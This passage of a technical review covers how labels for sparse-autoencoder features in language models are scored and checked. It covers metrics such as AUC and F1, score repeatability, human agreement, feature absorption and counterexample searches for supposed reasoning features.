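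Their method also searches a tree of possible labels and refines them over several rounds. They report that both the component format and the tree search improved the labels. As with the code-error feature, a label refined this way needs fresh near-misses for its final test.

Choosing test sentences by similarity also has a weakness, because the similarity measure determines which rival labels the test can rule out. Two sentences can be close in meaning but differ in the one word that activates the feature, or close in wording but differ in the relevant meaning. For a feature that responds to the letters "buff", sentences about protection would be poor near-misses, however similar they were to its top examples.

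### Many features with the same label

Even a label that describes a feature correctly may not distinguish it from others, because several features can share one description. McCann calls this *descriptive collision*. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings.

McCann analysed 722 features that people had labelled for an earlier study of how features work together. The features came from Gemma 2 2B and a small model, Pythia 70M. They had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. People had labelled 101 features "plural nouns" and another 36 "plural animate nouns".

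McCann also measures how much a label narrows down which feature it refers to. Identifying one of 722 equally likely features takes about 9.5 bits (log₂ 722). The labels supplied 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features (2²·⁸⁵).

These figures probably overstate the practical problem. The 101 features come from 18 places across many layers of two models, and a researcher who mentions a "plural nouns" feature will normally also say where it is. The sample also concentrates on grammar, especially singular and plural forms, so a random selection of features might share fewer labels.

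Several features sometimes share a label even within a single layer. In one case, ten features have the label "she", and in another, nine have the label "he". If a researcher reports that a model uses its "she" feature, knowing the layer would still leave ten candidates.

The people who wrote the labels often knew the labels were incomplete. Seventy features have additional notes, 39 of which contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". According to their notes, some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra or in scientific contexts. For these, the shared label is too broad, and plural nouns from other contexts would be good near-misses.

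McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, because they are also short and a language model writes them from fewer examples. This prediction has not been confirmed. Longer labels may be less likely to match word for word, but counting only identical labels would miss pairs such as "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural".

Detection can't reveal a collision because it scores one feature at a time. McCann proves a simple version of this. A detection score depends only on the label, the test texts and whether the feature fires on each text, so two features with the same label that fire on the same test texts must get the same score.

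The more practical case is two features that overlap only partly. Suppose one feature fires on string instruments and another on wind instruments, and both have the label "musical instruments". Random negatives seldom mention instruments, so the label could score close to 100% for both features even though it fails to tell them apart.

McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to test whether a label distinguishes its feature from similar ones. For each feature, a program finds neighbours, which are other features that fire on many of the same texts. It measures overlap by dividing the number of texts on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. It then chooses pairs of texts, one on which only the tested feature fires and one on which only the neighbour fires. A language model uses the label to estimate how likely the tested feature is to fire on each text. The score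 is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher probability to the text on which the tested feature fires.

In the invented example, one text might be about a violin and the other about a flute. The label "musical instruments" fits both, so the language model does no better than chance and the score is about 0.5. With "string instruments", the score should be close to 1. Since the tested feature has to be inactive on the flute text, the method also avoids the flaw in EleutherAI's neighbour test.

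If two features always fire together, no such pairs exist and the program can't compute a score for them. A shared label may then be correct for both, and the dictionary contains a duplicate. Comparing eight neighbours with four pairs each would take about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score.

McCann's alternative, which needs no further tests, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. However, this penalises a correct label just because other features share it, and a labelling model could avoid the penalty by rewording the label without making it more specific. McCann has not yet tried either score on machine-written labels.

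## Which scores can tell a right label from one too broad or too narrow?

Every test of a label ends with a single score, calculated from whether the label fits each test input and how strongly the unit fired on it. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scoring formulas and found that most do not reliably separate a right label from one that is too broad or too narrow.

Their example is a neuron that fires on pets. The six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

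| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If a neuron fires on all pets and nothing else, the right label is "pet". Recall (the share of firings that fit the label) is also 1 for the broader label "animal", because everything the neuron fires on is an animal. Precision (the share of fitting inputs on which the neuron fires) is also 1 for the narrower label "dog", because the neuron fires on every dog. Of these three labels, only "pet" gets an intersection over union (IoU) and F1 of 1.

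If *A* is the set of inputs on which the unit fires and *C* is the set that fit the label, the formulas are:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *C*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|*A* ∩ *C*| / (|*A*| + |*C*|)

The two always put labels in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Many papers use the area under the curve (AUC) instead:

AUC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

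Here *s*₁ is the label's prediction for a random input on which the unit fires, and *s*₀ is its prediction for a random input on which the unit is silent. If the label gives only yes or no, the prediction is 1 or 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Another common score is the mean activation difference, the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the label minus its average on those that don't.

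### Why rare concepts cause trouble

A test with six pictures, half of them pets, is easy to pass. Suppose instead that a unit fires on 100 of 100,000 texts, always with an activation of 10. The right label fits exactly those 100. A label that is too broad fits 1,000 texts, including all 100, and one that is too narrow fits 50 of the 100 and no other texts.

| Score | Right label | Broad label | Narrow label |
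|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 10 | 1 | 9.995 |

The broad label covers ten times as many texts as it should, yet its AUC is almost perfect. It fits all the firing texts and 900 of the 99,900 silent ones. A random firing text therefore gets a higher prediction than a random silent text 99.1% of the time and ties with it the other 0.9%. The 900 mistakes barely lower the AUC because the label gets the other 99,000 silent texts right. A researcher choosing between the two wrong labels by AUC would take the broad one.

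Mean activation difference has the opposite fault. The 50 firing texts that the narrow label leaves out raise the average activation of the other 99,950 texts by only 0.005, so the score barely changes.

AUC can also be calculated in the other direction, as the chance that a text fitting the label has a higher activation than a text that doesn't. The broad label then gets 0.55 and the narrow one 0.9997. Two papers may therefore both report an AUC, even though one paper's score misses labels that are too broad and the other's misses labels that are too narrow.

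### Two tests for the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues based two checks on these faults. Both start with a unit whose right label they know. In the missing-labels test, they mark a random half of the inputs that fit the label as not fitting. In the extra-labels test, they mark random other inputs as fitting until the label covers twice as many inputs. Either change makes the label worse, so the score should fall. They count a fall only if it is more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

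They ran both tests on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units every time. The table gives some of the results for real units.

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
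| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Correlation, half top examples | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

Only the first five passed. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for a "yes" changes.

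Most failures occur because the concept is rare. When a concept covers more than a tenth of the inputs, recall is the only score that fails the extra-labels test. If a perfect label fits a share *f* of the inputs, broadening it to fit twice as many lowers AUC by *f* / (2(1 − *f*)). The drop is 0.056 for a concept that covers a tenth of the inputs, but less than 0.0007 for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training text. A drop that small doesn't count as a fall in the score. Sparse-autoencoder features are often this rare.

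Adding random inputs is an artificial way to broaden a label, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real categories that contain the right one, and got essentially the same results. They regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a score to be good.

Correlation passes when the test inputs are a random sample but fails when half of them are top examples, which is how researchers usually run simulation. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. If we drew 25 firing texts and 25 random ones from the invented collection, there would be an 80% chance that the random texts included none of the 900 that the broad label wrongly covers. The broad label would then score exactly as well as the right one.

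A better formula can't make up for a sample that contains too few of the broad label's mistakes. A detection test with 100 firing texts and 100 random silent ones would include about one of the 900 silent texts that the label wrongly covers. The label's precision would appear as 0.99 instead of 0.10, and its F1 would be above 0.99. The researcher could correct for this by counting each silent text 999 times, since the 100 sampled texts represent 99,900, but the result would then depend on whether the sample contained none, one or two of the mistakes. A fully random sample avoids the bias, but the unit would fire on only about one text in 1,000.

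When a language model writes the test texts from the label, the test favours narrow labels, as the "stop" example showed. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to missing labels on the comparison texts, since the researcher usually hasn't checked which ones also contain the concept.

They also compared the scores on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They scored every neuron with every label and measured how consistently the right pairs scored above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets close to 0. Correlation did best (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81). Recall got 0.67, and correlation got only 0.66 when top examples made up half the sample.

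Precision did nearly as well as F1 (0.80), even though it fails the missing-labels test. This is probably because the wrong labels in this comparison included the right labels of all the other neurons, and most of those labels describe something unrelated. Telling "dog" from "lorry" is much easier than telling "dog" from "pet". Correlation has the further advantage of using the strength of each activation. Cosine similarity also uses activation strength, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that it depends heavily on a unit's average activation, and they have reservations about relying on it.

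### Do the scores repeat?

A score that passes both tests can still be useless for judging a particular feature if it changes when measured again. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change when a researcher makes a different but equally reasonable choice. They studied sparse-autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. Purity, which comes from Puri and colleagues, falls when unrelated texts strongly activate the feature.

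Each experiment varied one choice and kept the others fixed:

- the text collection (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of ten example texts from a feature's top 100 (five draws)
- the language model that wrote the label (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)

A separate experiment compared three designs of autoencoder. The number of features in each experiment was between about 160 and 270.

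The main measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if every feature keeps the same score whatever the choice, and about 0 if one feature's scores differ as much as scores from different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Each cell lists Pythia first and Apertus second.

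| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Label writer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Every score depends heavily on the choice of texts, whereas rewording a label makes little difference except to fuzzing. In all five draws, one Pythia feature got almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, which must be due to the texts because the label barely changed.

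Some of the variation between text collections may be real, since a feature can behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4. Both are general collections, so specialised features are a less convincing explanation there.

The near-zero values for random draws need more caution. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, although Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as mostly stable. Chance should not move an average over 239 features that far. The five draws also ranked in the same order by average score on Apertus. Something about each draw probably shifted all the features' scores together, perhaps which part of the top 100 its texts came from.

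A shift shared by all the features' scores lowers the intraclass correlation without changing the features' order, but the order was also unstable. For simulation, the ten best features in one draw were no more likely to be among the ten best in another than they would be by chance. A researcher who picks the best-scoring features from a single run for closer study may therefore be picking almost at random.

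These choices together produced more variation than the autoencoder's design did, for every score and on both models. The paper's text and its table give slightly different percentages, but design accounts for at most 15% of the variation in both. The differences between designs also depended on the score. On Pythia, two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation and by 0.01 on fuzzing.

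That is a serious problem for comparing scores from different papers. It matters less when one paper tests two autoencoders on the same texts with the same language models, because whatever raises one average will probably raise the other. Van der Ben and colleagues advise repeating a test with several random draws. They would distrust the scores if the intraclass correlation were below 0.5, or if the lists of best features overlapped less than twice as much as chance predicts.

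### Agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues checked five automatic scores against human judgement. People rated 81 labels on a four-step scale, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activations, using 700 texts in all and at least five for each label. The team then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the average ratings.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
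|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal (how much the label helps a language model predict the text) | 0.34 |
| Embedding match | 0.32 |

Fuzzing therefore agreed best with people, although van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable under every change they tried. Both results can be true because they concern different comparisons. Agreement with people depends on how the score ranks different labels, and even a noisy score will usually rank excellent labels above useless ones. For the score to be repeatable, each feature's score must change little compared with the differences between features.

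If each run of a test adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the features' underlying scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the intraclass correlation is 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10²), or 0.69. If the underlying scores have a standard deviation of only 0.04, the same noise gives a correlation of 0.14. Van der Ben and colleagues' fuzzing scores seem closer to the second case. On Pythia they averaged between 0.53 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, so there was little room for features to differ. The median fuzzing scores in Paulo and colleagues' main tests, given earlier, were well above that range.

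A person and an automatic scorer can also agree closely within each run even when the labels and their scores change between runs. If an unlucky draw of examples leads to a bad label, both will give it a low score. A new draw may produce a good label, which both will score highly.

Human ratings of this kind are also an incomplete standard. Raters judge how well a label describes the activations in a given text, so they have little reason to penalise a label that would also fit thousands of texts on which the feature does not activate. A score could match these ratings perfectly and still favour broad labels.

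### A bad label or a bad unit?

A low score may mean that the label is wrong or that the unit has no clear meaning to describe. Puri and colleagues try to separate these causes with four measures, which they call FADE.

| Measure | Question | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do texts written from the label activate the unit more than random texts do? | \|2 × AUC − 1\| |
| Responsiveness | Among natural texts, do those with the concept activate the unit more? | \|2 × AUC − 1\| |
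| Purity | Do the strongest activations fall only on texts with the concept? | Average precision |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the unit's activation make the model write more about the concept? | (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀), or 0 if negative |

AUC here compares activations on texts with and without the concept. Average precision is the share of texts above an activation threshold that have the concept, averaged over thresholds. In the last row, *R*₀ is the share of outputs about the concept when the unit is set to zero, and *R*max is the highest share that any change to the unit produces.

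For a text version of the pets neuron, the label "animal" would score low on clarity, because a language model given that label would write about bears and flamingos as well as dogs. It would score high on purity, because every text that strongly activates the neuron is about an animal. The label "dog" would score high on clarity but lower on purity, because texts about cats also activate the neuron.

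Puri and colleagues found the first pattern in a feature that fires on "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Its clarity was low and its responsiveness and purity were high, which suggests that the label should be more specific. For another feature, the label captured the main concept but purity was low, and they concluded that the feature was polysemantic. But the label "dog" would produce the same pattern for the pets neuron because it is too narrow. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to read the text that activates the unit but doesn't fit the label. Puri and colleagues accept a unit with several unrelated meanings as long as its label names them all.

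In Gemma 2 2B, sparse-autoencoder features had higher average purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Puri and colleagues attribute the lower clarity to labels that are close to a feature's concept but too imprecise for texts generated from them to activate the feature. They also found that, among a set of Llama 3.1 8B neuron labels that already had simulation scores, the top-scoring tenth had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity.

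Kim and colleagues put people back into the diagnosis. Their tool, DECODE, shows an expert a feature's activating texts, labels from three language models, and the scores of those labels. The expert then assigns the feature to one of five categories:

| Category | What is wrong | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a shared word form or spelling | Label writer |
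| Missed context | The label omits a shared topic or tone | Label writer |
| Noisy activation | The activating texts have no coherent pattern | Autoencoder |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder |

No score computed on one feature at a time can detect incoherent splitting. In one pair, the first feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the second fired on "state". Both labels were accurate, but one of the experts judged the boundary arbitrary because the first feature appeared to cover every such word except "state".

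Three experts used the tool on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each classified about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this count, 45% to 51% of features were well explained and 43% to 46% were noisy. Only 5% to 9% were poorly explained because of the label writer.

This seems to contradict Puri and colleagues, who blame imprecise labels for much of the trouble. The difference may come partly from Kim and colleagues' use of examples from all four quarters of the activation range, since a feature that is clear at the top and confused at the bottom could count as noisy. The classifier's judgements also matched a reference set of 233 features poorly, scoring 0.23 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65. One of the paper's researchers built the reference set with help from a language model, so these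 scores measure agreement with another opinion.

Kim and colleagues also tried a rule that used automatic scores and the similarity between features, with no human judgement. It passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% of them. The experts, with the classifier's help, identified 67% to 87%. They were also stricter, recognising 55% to 75% of the well-explained features against the rule's 84%. Overall, each expert did only slightly better than the rule. But the rule's errors are more dangerous for someone who plans to rely on the labels, because a passing score gives them no reason to suspect that a feature is noisy.

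A unit can be examined more directly without a label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call a feature interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, even if they can't put the difference into words. They show five short texts. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth is an intruder that activates other features but not this one. The task is to find the intruder, and guessing is right 20% of the time.

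Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. They found the intruder more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was somewhat less accurate, but across features its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. That is higher than any correlation above between automatic scores and human ratings, although here the humans and the model were doing the same task.

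In a variant of the intruder test, all five texts activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. When the intruder came from the weakest tenth of activating texts and the other four came from the strongest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the model should have done little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

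The intruder test uses no label, so label wording and the choice of label writer can't affect the result. The text collection and the random draw still can, and in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments those two caused most of the variation in every score except fuzzing. Like random negatives, the intruders are a weak test because they are usually about an unrelated subject. A near-miss intruder, such as a text about wolves among four about dogs, would test where the feature's boundary lies.

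The intruder test, used alongside a label's scores, helps to show whether poor scores are due to the label or the unit. If people find the intruder easily but the label predicts firing badly, the label probably needs rewriting. If both results are poor, the unit may have no pattern, or its pattern may not be visible in the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues report a feature of Gemma 2 9B that has no simple description in terms of its inputs, but activating it makes the model write words associated with reputation.

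## What turns up when researchers search for counterexamples?

Random texts test a label only on what they happen to contain, so some researchers search directly for misses and false alarms.

### Matching text that doesn't make a feature fire

If a feature does not fire on an input that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the feature is unreliable. Tian and colleagues isolate the feature's unreliability by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which a feature fires, ten of them from its strongest firings, and asked it for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages on which it fires. For a watermelon feature, one original passage was about the retail price of Densuke watermelons, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote a new one about a woman who craved watermelon during pregnancy.

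When the researchers also gave the model a machine-written label in early trials, fewer of the new passages made the feature fire, apparently because some labels were too general.

In Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. Features in the largest dictionaries therefore missed about twice as many matching passages. Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size increased in all seven autoencoder designs the researchers compared.

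A feature can have low sensitivity even if its label scores well. In one dictionary of a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

The generated passages might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing where each came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. A feature could still depend on a detail that readers overlook, but then the obvious label would also be wrong.

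The averages leave out many features, especially in large dictionaries. To be included, a feature had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its passages had to keep activating it after the researchers cut them to about 20 tokens. These rules excluded 51% of features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the million-feature ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about rare features or those that need a long context.

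### Feature absorption

Some misses result from how autoencoders learn. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes *feature absorption*, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific feature already supplies its contribution. The "math" feature described earlier, which does not activate on algebra, would be an example.

Their main example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short". A second feature fires on "short" instead. To see why training might produce this, suppose the layer represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and the word "short" by a direction *t*. Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. On the token "short", the layer's state is *s* + *t*, and an autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways.

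| Solution | What fires on "short" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "Starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | Only "short", with direction (*s* + *t*)/√2, at √2 | 1.41 |

Both solutions rebuild the state exactly, but training penalises total activation, and absorption has less of it. The encoder only has to keep the general feature inactive on "short". Weights of *s* − *t* do this, because (*s* − *t*) · (*s* + *t*) = 1 − 1 = 0. On other words starting with "S", the same weights give 1, so the feature fires normally.

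The real features fit this account. The "short" feature's direction overlaps with "starts with S" about a fifth as much as the general feature's direction does, but its activation on "short" is about five times as high. It therefore adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the layer. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter, removing the "short" feature hurt the answer far more than removing any other feature. Removing it had no significant effect if they first took the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

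They also trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four known concepts. It recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the more general feature no longer fired where the specific one fired.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those where fewer features fire at once, which may partly explain the drop in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues observed. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't fire at all and one specific feature has by far the largest effect. But their tests on language models covered only the first letters of words, so they don't show how common absorption is for concepts such as deception.

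Because of absorption, a label can be right about what a feature adds to the layer but wrong about when the feature fires. To predict firing, the label would need to list exceptions, such as "starts with S, except 'short'". Exceptions also matter for monitoring, because a general "harmful requests" feature may not fire on a type of harmful request that has its own feature. Researchers who find a miss therefore have reason to check whether another active feature points partly in the same direction.

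### Rare features and rewording

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different cause of misses in TopK autoencoders, which score every feature on each input, keep the *k* highest scores and set the rest to zero. A feature fires only if its score is positive and among the *k* highest, so it can stop firing because other features now score higher, even if its own score hardly changes.

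The researchers paraphrased texts and checked whether the features active on each original stayed active on its paraphrase. In GPT-2, features that fired on at least half of inputs almost always stayed active, but those that fired on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, which the study calls rare, often did not. Larger autoencoders usually have both more features and a higher *k*, so the researchers varied each separately.

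| Setting varied | Values | Average sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Features kept (*k*) | 32, 64, 128 | 0.65, 0.59, 0.50 |
| Dictionary size | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.58, 0.59, 0.57 |

Raising *k* lowered sensitivity, while dictionary size made little difference. A higher *k* also reduced the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the layer's activations, so a researcher who looked only at that error would have seen an improvement.

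This happens because scores near the cutoff are close together, especially when *k* is large. With *k* at 128, one rare feature had the 128th highest score on a text, 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the meaning, it fell to 155th and stopped firing. Among the firings closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend. Among dictionaries of the same size, average sensitivity was higher when more features fired at once. The results may differ because Tian and colleagues drew most of their examples from a feature's strongest firings, whereas Huang, Jiang and colleagues counted all firings. A higher *k* adds weak firings near the cutoff, which could lower the average without making strong firings less reliable.

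There are other reasons to be careful with these figures. A feature for the word "physician" ought to stop firing when a paraphrase uses "doctor", but that would be scored as a loss in the study. The researchers also averaged activations across each text before measuring sensitivity, although the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct the activations of single tokens. And a feature that fires on about one token in a thousand, like the Arabic script feature, would probably fire too seldom to fall within the study's "rare" category.

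Huang, Jiang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a penalty during training. If a feature fires on a text, the penalty applies when its score on the paraphrase isn't clearly above those of the features just below the cutoff. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.56, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. It helped only slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma 2 9B.

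### The search for a reasoning feature

The most thorough search for both misses and false alarms is Ma and colleagues' study of supposed reasoning features. It covers 22 configurations, each usually a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The main results come from 14 of them, which use two sizes of Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

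For each configuration, the researchers took 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary web text, each up to 64 tokens long. They recorded every feature's highest activation on each passage and calculated Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The 100 features with the highest *d* became the candidates. Their average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations, so many would have counted as reasoning features under the usual method of contrasting two bodies of text.

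In effect, a feature counted as a genuine reasoning feature only if it activated more strongly on reasoning than on other text, did not depend on particular words alone, and kept firing when the same reasoning appeared in different words.

In the insertion test described earlier, Ma and colleagues usually added three of a feature's most activating tokens to each of 500 ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of inserting words or short phrases, kept the one with the largest effect, and compared the result with 500 unaltered passages.

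| Cohen's *d* after insertion | Classification | Average share of features | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 44% | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 12% | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 18% | 14–25% |
| Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | Context-dependent | 26% | 10–55% |

The first three rows account for the 45% to 90% of features already mentioned, but some of these features respond only slightly to the inserted words. If activations followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that a passage with inserted words activated the feature more than an unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a *d* of 0.8. Excluding the weakly token-driven features lowers the range to 29% to 75% of features.

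A feature's response to inserted words also doesn't show that the words fully explain its activation. In the configuration with the fewest token-driven features, insertion raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. For a typical feature in this configuration, the inserted words accounted for about a third of the difference between ordinary text and reasoning.

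### Counterexamples from a language model

The context-dependent features had passed the insertion test, so Ma and colleagues chose up to 20 from each configuration for a second test. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, each feature's most activating tokens and some reasoning passages that strongly activated the feature. The model then generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects.

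In each round, Gemini wrote five passages that fitted the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, to try to trigger false alarms. It also paraphrased five reasoning passages to avoid the suspected pattern, which could produce misses. The search ended after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three false alarms and three misses.

A false alarm had to exceed half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages, and a miss had to stay below a twentieth of it. If the highest activation was 200, a passage without reasoning counted as a false alarm only above 100, and a paraphrase counted as a miss only below 10. The false alarms were therefore too strong to be noise at the bottom of the feature's range.

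None of the 248 features in the main tables passed, nor did any of 117 others from Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. Gemini linked most of them to phrases and styles that often accompany reasoning, such as "Let's break down" or the formal tone of a textbook.

One feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. It fired on instructions for packing china, but not on a paraphrased calculation of the time between half past ten and noon. Another feature responded to adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly" in first-person accounts of steps. It fired on a passage about stocking an office break room with coffee.

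Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering test on three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B. They added each feature's direction to the layer at twice its highest activation and gave the model two sets of difficult questions.

| | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| First feature | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Second feature | 10.0% | 20.2% |
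| Third feature | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Steering never improved the score. Ma and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence either way, since steering may change only the model's wording.

### Why an autoencoder might learn the cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect these results. A cue such as "let's break down" varies little, so a single direction can represent it. Reasoning about geometry, history and train timetables varies much more, and its representation may be spread across many directions. Each direction would then carry only a small component, and a penalty on activations removes small components first.

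Suppose the cue has strength 1 along one direction, while the reasoning has a total strength of about 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions, so that each reasoning component has a typical strength of 0.1. If the penalty reduces every component by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while about 95 of the 100 reasoning components are set to zero.

This differs from absorption, which occurs only when one concept is a special case of another. Here the cue survives only because it is concentrated in one direction.

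The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If the model had a direction that was active whenever it reasoned, whatever the subject, the autoencoder could represent that direction as easily as the cue. The calculation therefore explains why an autoencoder could miss reasoning, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

### Was the test fair?

A search for counterexamples would reveal little about reasoning if no feature could pass it. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. If a feature missed 10% of paraphrases, 50 independent attempts would produce at least three misses 89% of the time. Many features with good labels miss that often by Tian and colleagues' measure. Gemini judged each feature on all the evidence, but there was no fixed failure rate above which a feature failed.

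However, most features failed much faster than this would predict. In a count of 153 features, three-quarters of the searches ended within two rounds. By then, Gemini had written at most ten candidates of each kind and at least three of each had worked, a success rate of at least 30%. This is well above the miss rates Tian and colleagues found, but the comparison is not entirely fair because Gemini was trying to make the features fail and had seen which tokens activated them.

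Ma and colleagues don't report running the same search on a feature with a well-supported label, which would show how fast a good feature fails. "Arabic script" would be an easy test to pass, because Gemini would struggle to write Arabic without the script. The "addition" feature that Templeton and colleagues tested would be a better comparison because it is more abstract. If it also failed within two rounds, the reasoning features' failures would be much weaker evidence against their labels.

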